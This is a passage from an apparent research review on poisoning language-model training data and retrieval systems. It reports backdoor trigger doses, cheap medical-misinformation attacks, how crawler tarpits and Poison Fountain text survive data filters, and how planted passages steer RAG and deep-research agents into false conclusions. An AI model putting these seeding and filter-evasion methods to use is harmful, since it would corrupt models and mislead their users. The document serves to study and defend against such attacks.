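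Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison shows that comment sections are a large opening, but the two figures measure different things. A planted comment is a few dozen words on somebody else's page, while Wikipedia's share consists of whole articles. The 0.13% is also a share of crawled pages, whereas the 0.067% is a share of the finished corpus. Filtering removes most crawled pages, so the poisoned ones that survived would make up more than 0.13% of what was left.

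The estimate also assumes that every page with comments would accept the attacker's comment. Moderators and spam filters would stop many, and some sites require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only about 23% had a form that anyone could use without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the estimate would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how many comments would have stayed up. They calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 poisoned documents, which other researchers found was enough to plant a backdoor.

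Graf and colleagues ruled out advertisements as a route with the same method. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Advertising networks use scripts to fill the slots, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts. Even in a browser that did run them, most advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction cannot read.

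Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison, using GPT-4o-mini. Answers made of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and instructions repeated word for word in 1.0%. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but their trigger phrases survived in only 6.7%. False or one-sided claims in fluent language survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes most gibberish but often leaves false claims, such as wrong dates, in place, because the rewriting model is supposed to preserve a page's meaning.

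### From the corpus to the model

To see whether such comments would change a model, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Citroën over Renault, and mixed 40 of them for each pair into ordinary web text. The planted examples made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens. They then used 20 unseen examples per pair to measure how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models favoured the chosen company slightly more than half the time.

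The table shows the change from an unpoisoned model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after post-training on clean chat and safety examples:

| Model size (weights) | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 → +1.8 | +9.5 → +5.5 | +18.6 → +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 → +3.1 | +16.0 → +5.3 | +20.1 → +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 → +4.2 | +15.1 → +2.9 | +19.6 → +4.9 |
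| 709 million | +11.1 → +1.5 | +17.6 → +2.7 | +20.7 → +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 → +2.3 | +18.7 → +3.3 | +19.0 → +2.6 |

At the highest rate, the largest model moved 19.0 points towards the favoured company, from 52.5% to 71.5%, but post-training cut the shift to 2.6 points. Post-training erased a greater share of the effect in larger models, with the smallest keeping about 40% of it and the two largest less than 15%. When the same claims appeared without labels marking question and answer, post-training cut the largest model's shift from 18.2 points to −0.3. Some of the remaining effects may be noise, since the unpoisoned models ranged from 51.3% to 56.5% after post-training.

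The 0.1% rate in this experiment is a share of tokens, while the 0.13% from HalfLife is a share of pages. If a comment made up a twentieth of a typical page (37.5 of 750 words), comments on 0.13% of pages would supply about 0.007% of the text, which is closer to the middle column.

The experiment also involved heavy repetition. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so at the highest rate 52 million of them came from 40 short examples. If each example was about 50 tokens long, it appeared in the training data roughly 26,000 times at that rate and about 260 times at the lowest rate. A campaign that spread many different falsehoods over the same number of comments would repeat each one far less often. The experiment tested steering and did not test the effect of contradictory claims.

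### What the deployed tools have achieved

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provided measurements that the Hacker News argument over Poison Fountain lacked. In August 2026 they collected 2,000 responses from the service, almost all different from one another. Three researchers checked a sample of 322 by hand and found at least one defect in 219 (68.0%). The rate was 66.5% for code and 69.6% for ordinary text.

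The most common defect was broken logic, and more than half of the code documents also misused a real programming interface. About 42% of the text documents stated an invented fact. One was a fluent news item about a baseball game involving the nonexistent "Fort Worth Astros". The audit did not include ordinary code or web pages, which also contain mistakes, so it does not show how much worse the poisoned material is.

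Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt four public pipelines. Three of them, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, process web text. Besides Poison Fountain's text, the researchers tested two crawler tarpits. Nepenthes strings words together according to which words tend to follow one another in real text, and Iocaine produces mainly titles and links. The table gives the share of each kind of material that survived:

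| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than the average crawled page, mainly because only 28.1% of the crawled pages were in English. Of the crawled pages that passed the language filter, 33.2% passed FineWeb and 46.8% passed C4. The poisoned text therefore did worse than genuine English pages in one pipeline and slightly better in the other.

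The pipelines removed poisoned text mostly because of its form, not because it was false. Most of it imitates technical documentation, and a single rule about the form of words accounted for 97.2% of the removals. The same rule also removes real documentation. FineWeb kept 1.6% of the poisoned text written in this style but only 0.3% of the genuine documentation. Learned classifiers were no better at telling the two apart. On its own, DCLM-baseline's classifier accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text and 11.2% of real English pages, so the pipeline's low survival rate of 0.1% is due more to its fixed rules than to its classifier.

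The fourth pipeline, StarCoder2, selects computer code. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of files taken directly from the code-sharing site GitHub. Among documents the researchers had checked by hand, the share that were defective barely changed, from 66.5% before filtering to 65.2% after. The pipeline looks for duplicates, automatically generated files and odd formatting, but does not test whether a program does what it should. StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, not web pages, so the 93.6% figure applies only if someone uploads the poisoned code to such a repository. At least one tool already does this automatically.

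The filters removed most of the tarpit text, but many pages from a home-made tarpit on a blogger's website survived because they looked enough like ordinary pages, although their text made no sense. An estimated 69.1% of its archived pages passed FineWeb's filters and 63.6% passed C4's, based on a few dozen pages. Zhang and colleagues also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters and found that the survival rates of poisoned documents were within 6.4 percentage points of those of their clean counterparts.

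### How much has got in

Surviving a filter matters only if a crawler has collected the material. Zhang and colleagues found eight public addresses that Reddit users had named as serving poisoned or tarpit pages, then searched Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026 for their output. Three of the eight had pages in the archive:

| Source | Distinct documents |
|---|---|
| Nepenthes | 495 |
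| Home-made tarpit | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 |
| Total | 564 |

The six releases contained about 12.8 billion pages by Common Crawl's figures, so these documents made up roughly one page in 23 million. Poison Fountain, whose supporters want to serve a terabyte of text a day, accounted for about one page in 900 million. The home-made tarpit produced 179 archived pages, but only 55 were distinct because it often reused the same text.

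The true number is certainly higher. Two other websites, which belong to Iocaine's developer, supplied another 4,353 distinct documents, but Zhang and colleagues left these out of the total because no Reddit post in their data named the sites. Adding them brings the share to about one page in 2.6 million. All these sites belong to the tools' developers, and the search could not count ordinary site owners who use the tools without saying so. Searching for known samples of Poison Fountain's text would not help either, because the service generates new text for every request and its errors do not recur.

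At least one tarpit page has ended up in a finished dataset. Common Crawl captured 36 Nepenthes pages in two crawls in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues found one of them when they searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls. The page contained nonsense such as "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page among hundreds of millions is unlikely to affect any model, but it shows that tarpit pages can reach training data.

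Few people seem to be trying to poison training data. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 that described some action against AI. Only 151 of these (4.6%) concerned data poisoning, and 59 of the 151 came from Poison Fountain's community, where the developer wrote more than half of the posts. Many more were about detecting AI-written text or altering pictures so that models cannot learn from them. The study counted Nightshade, a tool that poisons image models, mostly under altered pictures, so a broader definition of poisoning would give a higher share. But its keyword search missed most actions that did not involve a named tool, such as opting out of training, and including those would lower the share.

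### Private pipelines

The leading AI companies keep their data pipelines private, and no outside researcher has measured how much poisoned text gets through them. Graf and colleagues tested one public pipeline and Zhang and colleagues tested four, but the results varied too much to be a basis for predicting how another pipeline would perform. Companies may filter more strictly than the public projects, but they may also collect more. For example, a crawler that runs scripts can read pages that Common Crawl stores without their text.

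A company could also have a language model check each document for errors, but none of the public pipelines does this. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human checkers and measured how well the models agreed with the humans using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the human checkers scored 0.92 among themselves on a similar measure. None of the six was among the strongest models available by late 2026, which might do better but would cost more to run over trillions of tokens. Three of the six flagged roughly the right share of documents as defective, but they flagged different documents from the humans.

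## What false and conflicting training data does to a model

The amount of bad data needed to damage a model depends on the kind of damage. About 250 documents can plant a fault that appears only after a certain phrase, even in a training set of hundreds of billions of tokens. False answers about one subject are harder to produce, because true text on that subject counteracts the false text. Making a language model worse in general has taken much more bad data, at least a tenth of the text in a round of training and usually half or more.

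### A fault behind a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, counting repeats. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and their training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

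The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The test measured perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visibly broken text.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so the successful dose was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

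420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens, about 22 times their share of the largest model's data, yet they worked no better. If the attack had needed a fixed share of the data, attacking the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) set that share at 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, which makes the attack much less practical.

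The number probably stays constant because even billions of clean tokens teach the model nothing about what should follow a trigger phrase that appears only in the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for any remaining dilution. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, giving the finished model a short round of extra training. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced an attack success rate above 80%, whether the training set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

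This reasoning does not apply to a false deadline, which competes with every page that gives the right one. The experiment also wasn't designed to make the models worse in general. In a related test, Souly and colleagues fed about 5,000 poisoned samples to Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Its accuracy on eight standard tests stayed within one percentage point of that of a version trained without the poisoned samples.

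A scorched earth attacker gains little from a rare trigger, because hardly any users would type it. A common phrase, such as the name of a ministry, would affect more people. But the phrase also appears in ordinary documents, followed by ordinary text, so the attack would probably need more poisoned documents.

In a data void, where little has been written about a topic, 250 false documents could do harm even without a trigger. If only 20 pages in the training data correctly give a local deadline, 250 false ones would outnumber them by more than twelve to one. The attack would then work because most of the data on the deadline is false, which is a different mechanism from a backdoor's.

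### Medical misinformation

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a 2025 New York University study in *Nature Medicine*, tested false articles that needed no trigger. TechSpot reports that the researchers chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile, a public collection of training data, mentions these 60 topics more than 14 million times. GPT-3.5 wrote 5,000 false articles on each of ten topics per field, and the remaining topics served as controls. The false articles might recommend a procedure that does not work or play down its risks. The 50,000 articles for one field cost less than $100.

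The researchers trained seven models with 1.3 billion weights, one on clean data and six on data in which false articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of all tokens. The study's supplement gives these doses as shares of each training batch, although TechSpot describes them as shares of the text on the chosen subject. Training used 31.4 billion tokens per model, so the lower dose was about 157 million. One field's false articles contained only about 30 million tokens, so each article appeared roughly five times at the lower dose and ten times at the higher one. The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the attacked topics and about medical topics that the false articles did not cover.

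The researchers then reduced the share of false text in the training data. The smallest share that significantly raised the rate of harmful answers was 0.001%, in a model with 4 billion weights trained on about 100 billion tokens. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the study's finding that 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate, led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This must mean percentage points, because the reviewers read only hundreds of passages, too few to detect a relative rise of 4.8% in a low rate. TechSpot reports that, at the same share, more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information. The two figures are compatible because TechSpot's is the total rate and Tangermann's is the increase.

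Some of the coverage exaggerated these results. Tangermann's headline read "the whole thing becomes compromised" at 0.001%, but by TechSpot's figure, about 93% of answers contained no false information. The university's own medical centre, NYU Langone, wrote that the team had injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4, but according to the supplement, the researchers poisoned only small models that they had trained themselves.

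The study is nevertheless some of the best evidence on scorched earth attacks through training data, because the false articles did not all make the same claim. Reviewers counted any harmful statement, so a model could do badly without repeating one particular falsehood. It is less certain how many articles an attack on a larger model would need. Assuming that the attacker needs a fixed share of the data, the researchers calculated that poisoning Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. If a fixed number were enough, as with backdoors, 2,000 would do. The fixed share seems the safer assumption because false medical claims compete with true ones, while backdoor triggers have no such competition, but published results do not settle which assumption is right.

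### Replacing a fact the model already knows

Developers often update a finished model by continuing to train it on newer text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether repeated falsehoods in such an update could replace well-known facts. They chose 52 facts and paired each with one plausible false alternative, such as Marseille for the capital of France. They then wrote many texts about each fact in the style of news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and academic papers, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on them. The share of texts that gave the false answer varied:

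| Texts giving the false answer | Model answers giving the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, at most about 64% |

According to the paper's abstract, doses of "50–100%" flipped more than 55% of responses, but in its detailed results the 50% dose flipped well under 55%. The models had already learned the true answers in pretraining, which may explain why an even split of texts produced false answers less than half the time.

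The models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one rather than becoming undecided. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25–35% at every dose. The switch was usually sudden and followed a long period in which the model's answers hardly changed. Under full poisoning, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

Repeating one falsehood therefore steers a model effectively but does little to make it erratic. Answers in Russian were a partial exception. When Churina and colleagues poisoned models in English and then asked about the same facts in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they were more likely to give an answer that matched neither the true nor the false version.

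The training text covered only the 52 facts, whereas in a normal update, texts about any one fact would make up a tiny part of the total. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as the balance between true and false statements about a fact. An attacker could shift that balance easily for a subject few people write about, but hardly at all for a widely covered fact such as the capital of France.

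### How a model learns from contradictory texts

Models are more accurate on facts that appear more often in their pretraining data, and the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes this dependence as strong. When pages disagree about a fact, a model is therefore more likely to learn the version that appears on the most pages, though a page's style and source also matter.

In *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Five texts about each person gave one set of facts in one style, and five gave a conflicting set in another. The researchers then measured which set the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 assigned a higher probability. It favored facts from newspaper-style texts over those from novel-style texts in 63.9% of comparisons, and over those from social media posts in 60.7%. It favored facts from correctly spelled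 texts over those from misspelled ones 59.5% of the time. In tests on Pythia models, the preference for newspaper style grew with model size.

The models could also learn which sources to favour. In another experiment, Li, Cao and colleagues attributed the conflicting facts to invented newspapers and had other texts agree with some of the newspapers more often than with the rest. The model then favoured the better-supported newspapers, even on facts that no other text mentioned. A site that publishes only falsehoods on well-covered subjects may therefore lose influence, while one that mixes a few falsehoods into accurate news may keep it.

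### The dilution argument

According to the dilution argument, random errors partly cancel out because they conflict, while consistent errors add up. Simple arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose 100 training pages give the correct flood-relief deadline, 30 June, and 300 give false ones. A model that simply reproduced these frequencies would give 30 June a probability of 25%. If all the false pages gave 31 July, that date would have a probability of 75%. But if they were split evenly among ten false dates, each would have a probability of only 7.5%, and 30 June would be the most likely answer.

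In general, with T true pages and F false pages divided equally among k versions, the truth remains the most likely answer as long as

T > F/k

If 100 pages give the true date, an attacker needs more than 100 pages to make one false date more common, but more than 1,000 if those pages are split evenly among ten false dates.

However, the total probability of a wrong date is 75% in both cases. A chatbot that always chose the most likely answer would be right every time in the ten-date case. Most chatbots pick from the likely words with some randomness, so this one could give a wrong date about three times in four, and a different one each time. Spreading the errors across many dates makes it hard to get a chatbot to repeat any one falsehood consistently, but can still make its answers inconsistent.

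Models do not simply reproduce the frequencies in their training data, and *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) measured how far they depart from them. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 mathematics problems appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced frequencies would therefore give the correct solution 50% of the total probability assigned to it and the possible errors. The errors were random in one version and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another. A separate set of larger models was also trained on errors determined by a pattern in the problem, such as the last digit of one of the numbers.

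| Type of error | Correct share, 86 million weights | Correct share, 418 million to 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| Learnable pattern | not tested | 43.1–44.7% |

The correct solutions gained 5 to 9 percentage points against random errors but nothing against a consistent false rule. The 48.8% figure was slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were shorter. Against errors with a learnable pattern, the correct share also fell below 50%, although Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved towards the false pattern or had just become less confident in the correct solution. This could matter for software-generated poison, whose errors may follow learnable patterns.

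The results also confirm that random errors only partly cancel out. With four random errors for every correct solution in the training data, the model gave the correct solution a probability of 36.1%. That is higher than the 20% it would have given by reproducing the frequencies in the data, but it still leaves most of the probability on errors. When a consistent false rule was four times as common as the truth, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

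The models' written solutions fit the same pattern. Krestnikov had the models always choose the most likely next character, so their answers did not depend on chance. The largest of the original models, with 86 million weights, solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors but only 35.5% after training on a consistent false rule. The random errors were spread across many different wrong versions, which helped the correct answer rank as the most likely.

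This effect can make models look better at finding the truth than they are. When Krestnikov compared each correct solution with just one error, the correct one won 87.4% of the time, mainly because the model also gave some probability to other possible errors. The first version of the paper relied on such comparisons, and the revised version withdraws several of its claims. The main result also has an unexplained exception, a consistent false rule that did worse than the correct solutions, which got 55.6%.

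The truth may be easier to learn from conflicting data in mathematics than in other subjects. The correct solutions to thousands of problems follow the same rules, so each one helps a model learn the others. A ministry's deadline does not follow from anything else in the training data, so random false dates might cancel out less well than random mistakes in arithmetic. Krestnikov also tested Wikipedia paragraphs with names swapped. When the swaps were consistent, such as Japan for France throughout, the true version had no advantage. The test could not give a meaningful result for random swaps.

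In the medical study, too, the false articles increased harmful answers at a dose of 0.001%, even though the articles varied. Few experiments directly address the case of ten false dates. Apparently no published test has planted many conflicting versions of ordinary facts in pretraining data and then measured how consistently the finished chatbot answers.

### Junk text and general decline

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether poor text makes a model worse overall. They trained four finished models further on posts from Twitter (now X) and defined junk in two ways. The first definition counted short, very popular posts as junk and used long posts with no likes, replies or shares as the control. The second used GPT-4o-mini to pick out posts with superficial or sensational content, including conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims.

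The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores on two tests after extra training on posts with different proportions of junk. The first test consists of difficult school science questions, which the model answers after reasoning step by step. The second measures how well it finds and combines information in long texts. Before the extra training, the model scored 77.2 on the first test and 93.9 on the second.

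| Junk share | Short, popular posts: science | Short, popular posts: long texts | Sensational posts: science | Sensational posts: long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

When such posts made up 20% of the training data, they had almost no effect on these tests under either definition. Short, popular posts did clear damage at 50% and above. Sensational posts, the category closest to misinformation, made little difference even at 80% of the data and caused a decline only when they made up all of it.

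The shortness of the posts seems to explain part of the damage. The model's most common fault was skipping its reasoning, and 84% of its failures after training on short, popular posts involved no reasoning at all. It may have learned to answer briefly from reading thousands of very short texts. Selecting posts by popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for length alone, so length is not the whole explanation.

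Xing and colleagues did not plant falsehoods or check whether the posts were true, so their experiment is better evidence about shallow text than about false text. They also used only about 1.2 million tokens of junk, a tiny amount for pretraining. The junk had a large effect because it came last, with little or no other data to offset it, and someone who can only post on the public web cannot arrange those conditions.

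Churina and colleagues also found signs of general decline. Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply at every share of false texts tested, even 10%. The same training without false texts caused a much smaller drop. The sharp fall fits poorly with the paper's claim that overall performance did not degrade, though scores on formal logic rose in the models with 7 billion weights. Such narrow training may also have made the models unusually fragile.

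Junk can also take up a model's limited capacity for facts. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on biographies of invented people. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the useful knowledge a model stored could fall by a factor of 20. This junk consisted of biographies of so many other people that each fact appeared only rarely. Highly repetitive junk did little harm, and marking the useful texts with something like a web address restored much of the lost capacity.

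By the dilution argument, many different falsehoods are less likely than one repeated falsehood to replace a particular fact, but they may waste more of a model's capacity. Poison Fountain's ever-changing text could in principle have this effect, but it would have to make up an enormous share of the training data to approach the proportion that Allen-Zhu and Li used.

In image models, attacks on single subjects can grow into general damage. Nightshade, a tool by Shan, Ding and colleagues (2024) at the University of Chicago, slightly changes pictures so that a model trained on them learns, for example, to draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. Fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's response to one such request, partly because a training set contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. The damage spread to related subjects, and poisoning many subjects at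 once left a model unable to produce meaningful images. In later work, *LightShed* (2025), Foerster and colleagues detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and could largely remove them.

### The effect of post-training

Studies disagree about whether backdoors survive post-training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples that answered German questions in English, and the switch to German almost disappeared. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor might not have any like them. Souly and colleagues say they did not test realistic post-training.

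Zhang, Rando and colleagues found in 2024 that two common kinds of post-training failed to remove a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish after a rare phrase, but mostly removed backdoors that unlock harmful answers. This may be because post-training teaches models to refuse harmful requests but ordinarily contains nothing about gibberish after a rare phrase. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, although they had added theirs after pretraining.

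The evidence on whether post-training removes false beliefs is also mixed. Zhang, Rando and colleagues reported that planted preferences survived post-training when 0.1% of the data was poisoned. Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed most of a planted preference in their larger models. These results may differ only in degree, since a small effect remained in Graf and colleagues' experiment. In the medical study, ten training passes through 16,407 medical questions and answers did not significantly reduce harmful output. However, that model had no other assistant training, and a sample of a few hundred passages could miss a modest improvement.

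Further training only partly reversed the general decline. Xing and colleagues took the model trained entirely on short, popular posts and trained it on 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the posts. Its score on science questions had fallen by about 20 points, and the best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the original. On long texts, the score had fallen by about 23 points and the remaining gap was 9 points. The repair therefore recovered most of the lost ability to handle long texts but little of the lost reasoning ability.

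### The effect of model size

Larger models offer no clear protection from backdoors. As the training set grows, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents but has more places to plant them. Souly and colleagues also cite Bowen and colleagues (2024), who found larger models more susceptible to poisoning.

How model size affects false beliefs depends on when researchers measure it. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models shifted more during pretraining but also recovered more during post-training. Churina and colleagues did no repair training after poisoning their models, and the largest gave the most false answers. In Krestnikov's experiments, the advantage of correct solutions over random errors did not grow with model size between 418 million and 3.08 billion weights.

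There is less evidence on general decline. Xing and colleagues report that it also occurred in larger models, but their main tests covered models with at most 8 billion weights. Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-weight model is also small by current standards, and it trained on about 20 tokens per weight. Developers now often use far more tokens per weight. The extra clean text can help outweigh false claims about well-covered subjects, but it may do little against a trigger that appears only in the attacker's documents.

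## What conflicting documents do to an answer

A false page that has almost no effect in training can still change a chatbot's answer when the chatbot retrieves it, because the model answers from only a few passages. In one test of fact-checking systems, one planted passage among five produced a false verdict 30–54% of the time, depending on the model. Conflicting documents can also make answers vary or stop a system from answering, but researchers have measured these effects less often. Most of the attacks become much weaker when the system can find many true documents on the same subject.

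### How retrieval works

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe the standard design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program called an encoder turns every text in a document store into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the system turns the question into numbers too and gives each text a score:

score = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

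Here Q is the question, T is the text, f and g are the encoders for questions and texts, and Sim measures how similar their outputs are. The system ranks the texts by score and passes the top few, often five, to the model along with the question. The model writes an answer based on them. A chatbot that searches the web works in much the same way, but it writes its own search queries and a search engine ranks the results.

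The score measures relevance, not truth. For a question about the flood relief deadline, a page that gives 31 July is as relevant as one that gives 30 June.

A handful of pages can matter because they compete for only a few places. Suppose 100 pages give the correct deadline, ten give a false one, and a search returns five of the 110 at random. The false pages make up 9% of the total, but the chance that at least one of them reaches the model is

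1 − (100/110 × 99/109 × 98/108 × 97/107 × 96/106) ≈ 0.38, or 38%

Real rankings are not random. An attacker can improve these odds by wording pages to match the questions people are likely to ask, and a search engine can reduce them by ranking established sites highly.

### Three results and how to measure them

When passages disagree, a system may give the correct answer or report the disagreement. It may also give a confident wrong answer, give different answers on different occasions, or refuse to answer.

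Most studies measure the attack success rate, the share of questions to which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. This suits attacks that steer the system toward one answer. In a scorched earth attack with ten false dates, any wrong date serves the attacker, so a better measure is the share of all answers that are wrong. Testers can separate the effect of the documents from gaps in the model's knowledge by counting only questions that the model answers correctly without documents.

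For erratic answers, testers can ask the same question many times and calculate the entropy of the results:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer i. If ten runs produce three different answers, which occur five, three and two times, the entropy is

H = 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49 bits

Entropy is 0 when all ten runs give the same answer and 3.32 bits when all ten differ. Testers first have to group answers that mean the same thing, such as "30 June" and "the last day of June". Entropy does not depend on which answer is true, so a system that gives the same wrong date ten times also scores 0.

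The measure of refusals is the share of previously answered questions that the system no longer answers. Refusing may be the right response when sources conflict and nothing favours one over another.

### Confident wrong answers

Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three public collections, whose document stores hold between 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts. For each question, they picked a false answer and added five short texts that supported it, which made up less than 0.0002% of even the smallest store. One part of each text made the retrieval software rate it as relevant, and the other stated the false answer. Eight models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, then gave the false answer to 88–99% of the questions.

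The retrieved passages in this test hardly conflicted, however. The system retrieved five passages at a time, and about 96% of those retrieved from the smallest store were planted, so the model usually received no genuine ones. When Zou and colleagues left out the part of each planted text written for the retrieval software, only about half of the retrieved passages were planted, and the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 69%. These simpler texts are more like ordinary false web pages.

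*ADMIT* (2025), a study of fact-checking systems, varied the number of planted passages among the five that a model received. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia:

| Model | 1 planted | 2 planted | 3 planted | 4 planted | 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30% | 36% | 47% | 53% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 54% | 59% | 63% | 81% |
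| QwQ | 53% | 72% | 71% | 80% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 67% | 72% | 76% | 92% |

A single planted passage among four genuine ones often determined the model's answer. Replacing the last genuine passage with a fifth planted one raised the attack's success rate against Gemini by 31 percentage points.

A model can answer incorrectly even when nobody has planted false documents. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 74 questions about common misconceptions that it had answered correctly from memory, this time giving it three passages with each question. GPT-4o failed to give the correct answer to 38% of the questions when all three passages came from Wikipedia, 42% when one passage was false, 46% when two were false and 57% when all three were false.

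The false passages also made the wrong answers sound more certain, and this effect was larger than their effect on the number of wrong answers. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), and the average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three from Wikipedia. Since the scale ends at 2, the wrong answers based on Wikipedia must have averaged 0.4 or less, so most of them were hedged.

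Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations, have more chances to find a contradiction but also more chances to find a false page. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested six combinations of agent software and model on 100 research tasks. They counted reports that endorsed the planted false conclusion, not those that only mentioned it. No report endorsed it without planted documents, but 54.7% did with one. Adding more documents made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0% with three.

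Before the test, five models with search tools, including the three that ran the agents, had classified every document as misleading when they checked it on its own. Timing mattered much more than the number of documents. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document was introduced before the research began, and in 85.5% when it was introduced just before they wrote the report, which left little time for other evidence to displace it.

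Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied a cheaper attack at Cornell Tech. They noticed that agents often retrieved the same Reddit threads and other user-written pages for many different questions on a topic. In a simulation, they added about 13 words to the search result for one such page, recommending an invented product or business, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin. They then ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o mini:

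| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Named the invention, if retrieved | Named the invention, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

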